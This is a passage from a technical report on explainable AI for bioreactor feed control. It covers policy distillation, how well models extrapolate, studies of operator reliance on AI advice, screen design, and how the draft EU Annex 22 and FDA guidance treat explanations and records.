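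They also tried OPLS in place of the network. The network had a lower squared error, but the paper's text doesn't give the difference, so a plant can't judge whether the gain was worth the loss of readability. They then used the full model to search for a better schedule of medium exchange. The model predicted that the new schedule would yield 50% more product than the best training run, and a follow-up run close to that schedule also showed a clear gain in productivity.

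In the running case, a hybrid model might calculate tomorrow's glucose from a mass balance and tomorrow's lactate from a network. The operator could then check the claim that less feed will leave less glucose, but not that it will leave less lactate. A display should show which part of the model produced each forecast.

### Rewriting a policy as a tree or a formula

Reinforcement-learning policies are usually neural networks, but an engineer can try to copy one into a readable form, a process called policy distillation. She runs the policy in a simulator, records the state and the chosen action at each step, and fits a decision tree or formula to the records. Small errors in the copy can take the culture into states that the records don't cover. She therefore runs the copy in the simulator, records what the original policy would have done in each new state, and fits the copy again.

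The argument for simple models is weaker when the goal is to copy a particular network, because it only supports the claim that some simple model will predict the data well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states that approximating an already chosen function will probably involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit. Training a small tree as the policy from the start may therefore work better than copying a large network.

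The one-step controller from earlier shows what the trade-off can look like. It feeds up to 40 mL/h but keeps tomorrow's lactate at or below 3.5 g/L. For today's lactate L, its whole behaviour fits in one formula:

feed = the smaller of 40 and 80 − 20L

Suppose a policy network had learned this behaviour and an engineer copied it into a tree with three leaves. The tree feeds 40 mL/h if lactate is at most 2.0 g/L, 35 if it is between 2.0 and 2.5, and 25 if it is between 2.5 and 3.0. Each rate is the average of the network's actions in that band. But at 2.5 g/L, feeding 35 mL/h takes lactate to 3.75 g/L, over the limit. To stay safe, the tree must use 30 and 20 mL/h for the upper two bands, so it feeds up to 10 mL/h less than the network when lactate is just above 2.0. Halving the width of these two bands halves the shortfall but adds two leaves. The formula has no shortfall, though an engineer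 would have to know or guess its shape.

A policy with memory, like the yeast controller that never measured sugar, is harder to copy, because a decision tree that uses only current readings can't respond to earlier ones. The copy would need earlier readings or an estimate of sugar as extra inputs.

If the plant runs the decision tree distilled from the network, operators need only read the tree to see how a recommendation was made. If the network still makes the recommendations and the tree is only displayed on the screen, the tree is a post hoc explanation and needs the same checks as any other. Published examples of policy distillation for bioreactors are hard to find, so it is unknown how much accuracy it loses on a real culture.

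### New cell lines, larger vessels and drifting sensors

Even a fair test on held-out cultures measures accuracy only under familiar conditions. Plants change cell lines, move processes to larger vessels and replace sensors, and the model that was most accurate on past runs may not be the most accurate after these changes.

A random forest can underpredict the titer of a more productive cell line. Its prediction is an average of titers from its training runs, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the best past run made 5 g/L and the new cells make 8, the forest will predict 5 at most. A linear model can predict higher titers, but the linear trend may not hold beyond the training data.

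Agarwal and colleagues fitted their growth equations to data from vessels of about a quarter of a litre, then used them to predict two runs at 5 litres. The predictions were clearly wrong after day 12.5. The team suspected that the larger system's filter was holding back waste and burst cells, and the company that ran the process confirmed that the filters differed. After the team added terms for the retained material and refitted four constants, the model matched both runs.

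They describe this as reliable extrapolation, which is too generous, because the good match came after the team had fitted the model to the same 5-litre runs. One of the new constants, for burst cells held back by the filter, was 0.023 in one run and 0.010 in the other, so the model may not predict a third run well. But the equations let the engineers connect the error to a piece of equipment, which would have been much harder with a single network.

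Readable relationships can fail in new conditions too. In the team's early runs, ammonia seemed to explain why cells died faster. In a later campaign with a modified recipe, that link disappeared, but the link between cell death and calculated burst cells held. A short formula based on ammonia would have been easy to read and accurate on the early runs, but wrong on the later ones.

Sensor drift is another risk that Gerstweiler and Zhang expect to be more common in production than in the laboratory. Its effect depends on the form of the model. If a lactate reading drifts from 1.95 to 2.05 g/L, the one-step formula lowers the feed from 40 to 39 mL/h, while the safe three-leaf tree lowers it from 40 to 30. With either model, the engineer can calculate the change in advance. With a neural network, she would have to run the model across the range of plausible errors for every combination of readings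 that matters.

Few bioreactor studies from 2025 or 2026 compare readable and opaque models on a new cell line, a larger vessel or a drifting sensor. Kubra and Shaik caution that their results may not apply to batch or perfusion cultures, and Riezzo and colleagues used only simulated runs. A plant can still make the comparison itself. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that sell black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A plant buying a feed-control system could write this requirement into the contract, with its newest campaign as the test set and the difference in accuracy stated in milligrams of antibody per litre.

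## Do explanations help operators decide better?

An explanation helps if operators accept good recommendations and reject bad ones more often with it than without it. Operators may like an explanation and follow the recommendation without deciding any better. Researchers have measured decisions directly in experiments with factory workers, doctors and students, and the results are mixed.

### When acceptance rises and decisions get worse

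Suppose an operator responds to 100 feed recommendations in a simulator, where the engineers know the right answers. Eighty recommendations are good and 20 are bad. These invented results compare a screen that shows only the action with one that adds an explanation:

| | Action only | Action and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Bad recommendations accepted (of 20) | 4 | 14 |
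| All recommendations accepted | 74 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 80 |

The operator makes six more mistakes with the explanation, although a plant that tracked acceptance would call it a success. She could have got 80 decisions right by accepting every recommendation. If rejecting a good recommendation does one unit of harm and accepting a bad one does five, the explanation raises the total harm from 30 units to 76.

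Acceptance also includes cases where the advice made no difference. Suppose the operator writes down her own choice before she sees each recommendation, and that choice matches 60 of the good recommendations and 2 of the bad ones. Then 62 of the 88 acceptances only confirmed what she already intended. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that leave such cases out, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them:

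relative AI reliance = wrong first choices corrected ÷ all wrong first choices that met good advice

relative self-reliance = right first choices kept ÷ all right first choices that met bad advice

With the explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 10/20 (50%) to 14/20 (70%), while relative self-reliance falls from 16/18 (89%) to 6/18 (33%). The explanation has made the operator better at taking good advice and much worse at resisting bad advice. Her total number of switches to the system's choice rises from 12 to 26 of the 38 disagreements, but that total doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between how much people rely on advice and whether they should.

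Trust is an attitude, so it is an even less direct measure of how well operators decide. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Satisfaction has a similar weakness. The experts scored the greenhouse explanations for clarity and usefulness, but nobody tested whether the explanations improved their decisions.

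These measures are hard to collect in a working plant. Once an operator has cut the feed, nobody can observe what the full feed would have done to the same culture. Bad advice may also be rare. If a system makes one recommendation a day and 5% are bad, it would take 400 days of culture, or about 29 two-week runs, to collect 20 bad recommendations. In a simulator with planted errors, operators can encounter that many in a few sessions.

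### Operators' needs and the MPC off switch

*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), a paper led by researchers at the automation company ABB, compares operators with the other people who use AI in a plant. Operators have less time than process engineers, and their expertise often depends on experience with one plant rather than on theory. They therefore need to know the reason for the current recommendation more than how the whole model works.

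An explanation takes time to compute and time to understand. Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured how long people took to understand an explanation. They suggest starting with a simple reason and letting the user open more detail. They also think that examples from past runs may suit process data better than feature attribution, though they knew of no case where such examples had been used to explain data from many sensors over time. They present these ideas as theses that still need testing, and the paper reports no experiment with operators.

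They also warn that operators who lose confidence in unexplained machine learning will probably turn it off, as they sometimes do with MPC. For evidence, they cite a 2015 paper by Forbes and colleagues on industrial MPC. Pathak and colleagues mention "numerous reported instances" of operators disabling MPC that they could not understand, but do not say how many or describe any of them.

The reports are believable, since the reason for an MPC move may lie downstream, where the operator can't see it. But the two papers don't establish how often operators switch MPC off because they don't understand its moves, or whether an explanation would have prevented it. They also don't show that the operators were wrong, since switching MPC off may be the right choice when its process model is outdated. A plant could investigate by recording each switch-off with the operator's reason, then having an engineer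 check whether the controller's move was sound.

### Heat maps for inspectors and radiologists

Explanations helped workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 of them to check 200 photographs of circuit boards within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking where the AI suspected a defect. The team then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

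| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI calls followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI calls overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal images and on images with a defect or lesion. In the factory, the heat map improved accuracy on both kinds of image. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without it. Nearly three quarters of those with heat maps did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%.

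The radiologists' overall accuracy also rose, but the share of the AI's mistakes that they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. The invented table shows the same pattern, except that here the gain from following good advice outweighed the loss from following bad advice. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five of the 50 X-rays, so the radiologists received little bad advice. It was also wrong on about five of the 200 circuit boards, so the results for wrong calls depend on very few images in both experiments. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the drop in the radiologists' overruling rate.

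A factory worker could compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see whether a part was missing. A shadow on a lung is probably harder to judge, even when a heat map points to it. A bioreactor operator can check a glucose reading against a sample, but she can't immediately see whether less feed will help the cells. The Siemens result is therefore good evidence that explanations help when a person can verify them immediately, but much weaker evidence that a bar chart helps an operator judge a recommendation to cut the feed.

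### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In the invented table, the operator's own first choices were right 78 times and the system's 80 times. Together, without the explanation, they made 86 correct decisions, so they did better than either alone, unlike the average team in the experiments.

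Results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations. That goes too far, because their analysis compares experiments with different tasks and different people, so explanations that helped in one task could cancel out those that did harm in another. The Siemens experiment, by contrast, changed only the heat map.

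The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If that holds in a plant, an experienced operator will gain from advice that a new operator cannot judge, whether or not it comes with an explanation.

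More recent work hasn't settled the question. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply to trained operators.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. It defines an explanation's value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and reanalyses two earlier studies. When people had to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations helped little, because they contained almost nothing people could not see for themselves. An explanation such as "Lactate is high" has the same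 problem if lactate is already on the operator's screen. A forecast, or a warning that the glucose sensor may have drifted, would give the operator new information.

### A simulated control room

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to an operator's job than sorting pictures. Their 48 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most were students, many of them taking a master's in chemical engineering. All had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had a decision support system.

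The system combined a probability model, based on the plant's physics, with reinforcement learning. For example, when automatic control of a tank's nitrogen supply failed, the probability model recommended a manual setting of 4 to 7 m³/h and the reinforcement learning policy narrowed this to 5.6. If the policy's setting fell outside the model's range, the system showed only the range. The system also told the volunteers what had failed and what could happen next.

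The volunteers with decision support reacted faster in two of the three scenarios. In the hardest, where a reactor could overheat, reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups. The volunteers with decision support were also less frustrated, but they did worse on questions during the run about what was happening and what their actions would change. The two groups did not differ significantly on a question about what they planned to do. Their ratings of their own awareness, collected after each scenario, did not differ significantly either, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the worse answers during the run.

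A second paper on the experiment makes the overall result less certain. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) also reports faster responses and fewer alarms with the AI, but about equal success in recovering the plant. It rates overall performance higher without the AI, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues rate it higher with the AI. Both papers base this rating on recovery time. Abbas and colleagues found that recovery time was shorter with the AI, so one of the papers may have reversed the scale.

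Neither paper can show what the explanations contributed, because one group received advice and reasons together and the other received neither. They also can't show whether people would have caught bad advice, since the analysis treated the system's settings as the best available.

None of these experiments involved bioreactor operators. imec writes that explanations build operators' trust and could shorten the years it takes to learn a process, but it doesn't report any measurements of operators' decisions.

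### Over-reliance, alarms and time pressure

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. People may do this because they trust the system more than their own judgment, or because it has been right so often that they have stopped checking. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting correct advice.

Slow processes make over-reliance harder to notice. In *Shadow operator* (2023), two operators supervised an algorithm that ran a simulated air separation plant and was deliberately programmed to make mistakes. The operators needed at least 114 seconds to take over, partly because the effects of a wrong decision took a while to appear. Two people are too few for a general estimate, but the difficulty is much greater in a bioreactor. At Boehringer Ingelheim, the lactate damage appeared about a week after its cause.

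Operators have to divide their attention between alarms and explanations. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how 92 people behaved in the formaldehyde plant with four set-ups. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but nobody did. Several of the people who had the AI did not immediately notice its suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps.

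Many participants preferred the written procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both, saw an apparent conflict and stopped using the AI. These observations don't come from a comparison between groups, but they describe problems that a more faithful explanation would not fix. For example, operators who are too rushed to read a procedure would not have time to check the AI's reasons. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses the same type of plant to study whether records of operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms.

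A feed recommendation usually allows more time than a reactor alarm. The operator in the running example may have only minutes to spare for this vessel, but the culture can often wait a few hours. If the feed runs at 40 mL/h instead of 26 during a four-hour delay, the vessel receives an extra 56 mL. With the same 100 g/L feed and 20-litre vessel as before, this is 5.6 g of glucose, or about 0.3 g/L. The glucose sensor's typical error is larger than that, so taking another sample first would do little harm.

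### The operator's screen

The screen for the running case should therefore be short, and it should help the operator to refuse the advice as well as to follow it:

| Part | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Cut feed from 40 to 26 mL/h. |
| Main reasons | Compared with a usual day 7: lactate is 3 g/L instead of 1 (−8 mL/h); glucose is 6 g/L instead of 4 (−6 mL/h). |
| Expected result | Glucose tomorrow about 1.7 g/L lower than at 40 mL/h, if the cells keep consuming it at the same rate. No reliable forecast for lactate. |
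| Uncertainty | A glucose error of 0.5 g/L either way would change the recommended feed to between 24 and 28 mL/h. |
| Waiting | Four more hours at 40 mL/h would add about 0.3 g/L of glucose. |
| Do not accept if | A new sample differs from the glucose sensor by more than 1 g/L; viability is below its usual day 7 range; or someone has changed the lactate probe since the last sample. |

Two reasons are enough here because they account for the whole cut. A process engineer who wants to see how glucose and lactate interact, or to look at similar past runs, can open a second page. For a recommendation from model predictive control (MPC), the main reason would be the forecast and the limit it would break.

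The last row, like the reference picture at Siemens, lets the operator check the advice against evidence the model may not have. Low viability matters because weakened cells also leave glucose unconsumed, and cutting the feed would not fix the cause. The process engineer should set the thresholds from the plant's data. The 1 g/L in the table is twice the sensor's typical error. The software should also check each feed rate against the approved range and never display one outside it.

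Amazu and colleagues recommend that the display use the same names and number of decimal places as the procedures. They also advise keeping ordinary buttons away from the emergency shutdown button, which one participant pressed while trying to close a window. To avoid apparent conflicts with the procedure, the screen should name the step that allows a feed change. The AI's recommendation should have a fixed place on the screen and shouldn't add another alarm.

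They also suggest that operators judge the situation themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. They based this idea on watching participants and did not test it. The screen could ask for the operator's preferred feed rate and then show the AI's 26 mL/h. This would take extra time, so it suits routine feed decisions better than emergencies, but it would also record the operator's initial choices, which are needed to measure reliance on the AI.

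The participants were often unsure whether their actions had worked, so some abandoned the recommended steps. The screen should therefore compare the forecast with the measured glucose the next day. If glucose would otherwise have stayed at 6 g/L, it should be about 4.3 g/L after a day at the lower feed rate. A sample at 5.5 g/L would suggest that the cells are consuming less glucose than in the model, and the operator should find out why before accepting another cut in the feed rate.

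## What will regulators and inspectors ask to see?

An inspector may review the feed cut months after the run, when the culture is gone and the operator has forgotten the details, and can then judge the decision only from the company's records. The most specific guidance on what to record for an AI system is a European draft. Under the draft, companies would examine the reasons for a model's recommendations during testing, before release, but would not have to show a reason with each recommendation. The United States has no comparable text on process control, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been strict about AI output that nobody reviewed.

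### The status of the European draft

The draft *Annex 22* would add an annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). European inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of inspection authorities from many countries. The public could comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final version by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a slightly looser target, which is only for the inspectors to send a final text to the European Commission in the fourth quarter. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

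Much of the argument is about which kinds of model to allow. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts at a workshop on generative AI that EMA arranged for 30 June and 1 July 2026. They include how the annex could accommodate models that keep learning, and whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of safeguards and human oversight. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether to judge a model by its impact and risks instead of by whether it is deterministic.

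None of the published workshop questions is about feature attribution. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) commented on the draft line by line but skipped both clauses on explanations. It objected in general to text that prescribes how companies should meet a requirement, which could apply to the naming of SHAP and LIME. In early November 2026, companies still had only the July 2025 wording to work from.

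### Explanations during testing

The draft covers models trained on data and used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stop learning before use (static) and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic).

During testing, the system should record which features in the test data contributed to a particular classification or decision, with SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable (clause 8.1). Before the company approves the test results, it should review those features to make sure the model relies on relevant ones (clause 8.2).

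In the running example, the company would test the finished model on recorded cultures set aside for this purpose and save each input's share of each feed cut. A process engineer would check that the cuts came from readings such as lactate and glucose, not from something like the vessel number. After release, no clause requires the operator's screen or the batch record to show shares such as "lactate −8, glucose −6".

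Trade summaries can overstate the duty in clause 8.1. GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft*, for example, says the rationale must be visible whether the model accepts, rejects, classifies or flags a product, which would be a much heavier duty. A company may still have good reasons to show live explanations. If it shows them, they become part of the system, and under clause 10.1 the company should document any change to that system and consider testing it again.

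The wording of clause 8 is unclear in places. It refers to a "classification or decision", while the clauses on confidence also mention predictions. A feed recommendation is arguably a decision, but a glucose estimate of 6 g/L is neither a classification nor a decision. The glossary defines a feature as a pattern in data that can be reduced to a simpler representation, and ISPE calls this definition abstract and ambiguous. For the soft sensor at AstraZeneca, the features could be the individual wavelengths or the five combined variables, and an engineer would review a very different chart in each case. The draft also doesn't specify a baseline or a test of faithfulness, so a company could follow clause 8.1 with attributions that nobody has checked against the model.

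Other clauses affect whether the attributions come from a fair test. Developers should never have had access to the test data, and the final test should not use physical objects that were used in training unless the features are independent. If a culture counts as a physical object, this would rule out training on some days of a culture and testing on the others, which is the likely weakness of the titer models built on AstraZeneca's records. Clause 5.6 discourages generated test labels, such as the titers that Kubra and Shaik filled in with another model.

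Clause 5.2 may be the hardest to satisfy, because every subgroup of the test data should be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. If a plant splits its 20 test runs evenly between two vessel sizes, the standard error of a 90% accuracy is about 7 percentage points for all 20 runs, but about 9.5 for the 10 runs at each size.

### Confidence and the operator's role

Under clause 9.1, the system should log the model's confidence in each output during testing, where applicable. Under clause 9.2, the company should set a threshold and consider reporting "undecided" when confidence is very low. AstraZeneca's glucose sensor already computed a suitable measure, its 99% prediction interval.

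The feed rule in the running case has no confidence score, but the software can calculate how far a sensor error would move the advice. The range of 24 to 28 mL/h on the operator's screen is tolerable. A glucose error of 2 g/L would widen it to 18 to 34 mL/h, and the screen could then show "undecided, take a sample". ISPE wants to limit clause 9.1 to classification. That would exempt soft sensors and feed advisers from logging confidence, although an uncertain reading is one of the best reasons to question a feed cut.

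Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a model informs a person's decision and the company has tested the model less because that person is involved. The company should then describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. It should also keep records, and may have to review or test every output. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes this as trading model testing for monitoring people. He considers the monitoring harder because most teams have far more practice at testing software. The evidence that people catch wrong advice is mixed, so a company would usually do better to test a feed model fully.

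ISPE objects that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It suggests automatic monitoring that alerts an expert when something looks unusual. A case from Bhandari's work partly supports this. A client's AI tool proposed risk ratings for manufacturing deviations, and quality staff approved each one because it looked reasonable. When the team compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when they were missing. This is one consultant's account of a text classifier, but a feed adviser could fail in a similar way.

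Suppose half of a plant's feed recommendations are cuts, but one vessel gets 18 cuts in 20 recommendations. If the vessel were like the others and each recommendation were independent, it would get 18 or more cuts only about once in 5,000 times. Recommendations within one run are not independent, so the true odds are less extreme. That vessel's lactate probe would still be worth checking, even if the explanation "lactate is high" had looked convincing each time.

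### Four systems under the draft

Before applying the draft, a company has to decide whether its feed adviser is critical. That depends on whether the adviser has a "direct impact", a term ISPE complains the draft never explains. Feeding does affect the product, since steadier glucose at AstraZeneca reduced unwanted attachment of sugar to the antibody. A company could reply that its software recommends only feed rates within the validated range, where the company has already shown that the product is acceptable. Having an operator involved does not by itself make the adviser non-critical, because clause 3.3 provides for human decisions within critical applications. A cautious company would treat the adviser as critical.

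A frozen soft sensor fits the draft best because it was trained on data, no longer learns, and always gives the same glucose estimate for the same spectrum. If it is linear, the engineer can calculate each wavelength's contribution exactly for a stated baseline, rather than estimate it by sampling. A sensor that recalibrated itself after every laboratory sample would be dynamic, and under the draft a plant should not use it in a critical application.

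The draft excludes explicitly programmed models, so model predictive control (MPC) on purely mechanistic equations falls outside it. This is less certain when the constants in those equations are estimated from data. In the one-step controller described earlier, each mL/h of feed adds 0.05 g/L of lactate. If an engineer estimated that 0.05 from past runs, doing so meets the glossary's definition of machine learning, which is optimising a model's parameters from data. Taken literally, that definition would also cover an ordinary calibration line, which the drafters probably did not intend. A hybrid model is a clearer case because its learned part is within scope.

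MPC that falls outside Annex 22 still comes under Annex 11, the guideline on computerised systems, so an inspector would examine the controller as software. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* summarises a revised Annex 11 that puts more emphasis on risk management, audit trails and security. Clause 8 of Annex 22 would not apply, but the binding limit and the forecast would still be useful to the inspector.

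The glossary lists reinforcement learning (RL) as a form of machine learning, so a frozen RL policy is within scope if it is deterministic. The yeast controller with memory was trained with soft actor-critic, a method that teaches a policy to draw its actions at random from a range. An engineer would have to make the policy choose a single action each time, such as the average. Because the controller has memory, the same yeast reading can still lead to different actions after different histories, so the policy is deterministic only if "identical inputs" includes the whole history. The photobioreactor policy from Gil and colleagues, which adjusted itself daily, would probably count as dynamic.

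Testing an RL policy under the draft would also be awkward. The clauses on test data are written for labelled examples, but nobody knows the correct feed rate for a past culture. A simulator could supply that rate, though the draft discourages generated data. Clause 4.3 also says the model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would have to measure how well its operators choose feed rates now.

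The draft explicitly excludes language-model advisers from critical uses. The exclusion would still apply if the model were frozen and made to give the same answer to the same input, although this would remove the stated reason for it. In non-critical uses, a qualified person should be responsible for checking that the output is suitable. The draft does not specify whether a language model that only puts another model's reasons into words, as in TalkToAgent, is part of the critical application. It is safer to assume that it is, because its explanations can change what the operator does. Using a fixed text template instead of a language model avoids the problem.

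In February 2026, industry groups asked EMA to allow language models in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. The regulators said they had no position yet. If the final annex bases its rules for models on risk, the conclusions for the self-adjusting policy and the language model are the most likely to change.

### American guidance and a warning letter

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance proposing a framework for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular purpose, called the context of use. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the guidance applies when AI produces information that could be used in regulatory decisions about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) still called it a draft in March 2026, so a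 company should check its status before relying on it.

This guidance could matter if a company used soft-sensor estimates as evidence in an application to the FDA, but a daily feed decision falls mainly under the existing manufacturing rules. Arnold & Porter note that these rules do not specifically address AI but consider them flexible enough to cover it. A company would have to justify the feed adviser as it would any other process control.

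The FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* covers designing AI around people, weighing its risks, following standards, defining the context of use, drawing on several disciplines, governing and documenting data, building models soundly, matching performance tests to the risk, managing the model throughout its life, and giving clear, essential information. Developers "can consider" these principles, so following them is not a new requirement. None of their headings mentions explanations, although the last comes close. Industry groups told EMA in February that they also needed templates, checklists and examples.

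An FDA warning letter from April 2026 is more forceful. *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a drug maker told inspectors it used AI to write specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found a violation because the company had not reviewed those documents properly. The case did not involve process control, but the letter also included a general statement that an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The acting head of the FDA's drug centre later added that this review must happen before anyone acts on the output or recommendation.

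Taken literally, this would mean the operator in the running case could not cut the feed until someone from quality had approved the 26 mL/h. That would be slow but possible for a daily feed change, and absurd for a stirrer speed that changes every half hour. Quality staff could instead approve the model, the permitted range and the operator's procedure in advance, and review the records afterwards. That seems a sensible reading for a well-tested adviser, but the FDA did not confirm it in the letter. The National Law Review also asks how much review is enough, and notes that quality staff have little incentive to do less while the answer is unclear.

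### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a separate law from 2024, sets extensive duties for "high-risk" systems, but a bioreactor feed adviser is probably not one of them. As adopted, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery or pressure equipment, that an outside body has to assess. It also lists sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Making medicines is not on that list. Advice on feeding cells is not normally a safety component, though software that keeps a pressurised vessel from bursting could be.

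The list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, which a company might not expect. If a plant used AI to monitor its operators' consistency under clause 3.3 of draft Annex 22, that tool might be high-risk even though the feed adviser was not. A company should have a lawyer check both systems against the current text of the Act.

### How much assurance a SHAP review gives

The best argument for clause 8.2 is that a reviewer can catch a model that relies on an absurd input. In Bhandari's case, attributions would probably have shown that ratings depended on the word "sterile", if the test data included the packaging site. If one of Kubra and Shaik's final models had relied on the number that stood for each culture's name, a SHAP chart could have shown this immediately. The review takes little work, happens before the model affects a patient's medicine, and produces a signed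 judgement that an inspector can question.

A reviewer reading a SHAP chart mostly judges whether the features look plausible. A feed model can rely on lactate and glucose, as she expects, and still recommend a feed cut that starves the cells. SHAP values also depend on the baseline and can change after retraining, so a company could choose the most favorable chart without falsifying anything. The reviewer may also reject a good model. If the model uses osmolality because the lactate probe often fails, osmolality's high rank could look like a mistake even though using it makes the advice more reliable.

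A SHAP review is therefore useful for finding gross errors, but an inspector should not take it as evidence that the recommendations are right. Results on whole cultures that were not used to develop the model are much better evidence.

An inspector could also ask whether the review has ever caught an error. The company can test this by planting some. An engineer trains five copies of the model that rely partly on the vessel number, mixes their charts with those of five sound models, and tells the reviewer only that there are five of each. A reviewer who guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly. The draft does not require such a test, but the test would show much more about the review than ten signed approvals would.

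### Records for one recommendation

Clause 10.5 does not specify which records of human review to keep. GMP Insiders suggest the recommendation, the operator's decision and any departure from the advice. A company that wants to reconstruct the day 7 feed cut would need somewhat more:

| Record | In the running case |
|---|---|
| Time and place | Batch, vessel, culture day, when the advice appeared and when the operator answered |
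| Software | Versions of the model and the explanation method, and the approved feed range in force |
| Readings | Glucose 6 g/L and lactate 3 g/L, with their times, instruments and last calibrations; the raw spectrum if glucose came from a soft sensor |
| Advice | Cut the feed from 40 to 26 mL/h; 24 to 28 mL/h allowing for sensor error |
| Explanation | The exact text and numbers on the screen, including "compared with a usual day 7" |
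| Decision | The operator's name, the rate she preferred before seeing the advice, the rate she chose and her reason |
| Action | The set point entered and the volume that the pump delivered |
| Result | The next glucose sample beside the forecast of 4.3 g/L, and any investigation that followed |

The inspector would check these against the file on the model. Under the draft, that file should include the intended use, the test plan, the actual test data, the recorded features and the approval of the results. The company should have and review this documentation even if a supplier built the model, so it needs to secure access in the contract.

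A company should save the explanation shown to the operator, even though the draft doesn't require it, because recalculating it later may give a different answer. Suppose the plant adds new runs to its history, which raises the usual day 7 lactate from 1 to 1.5 g/L, while the feed rule stays the same. The Shapley values for the same readings change from −8 to −6 mL/h for lactate and from −6 to −6.5 mL/h for glucose. An inspector who recalculated them would find that glucose was the main reason for the feed cut, although the operator's screen had shown lactate as the main reason.
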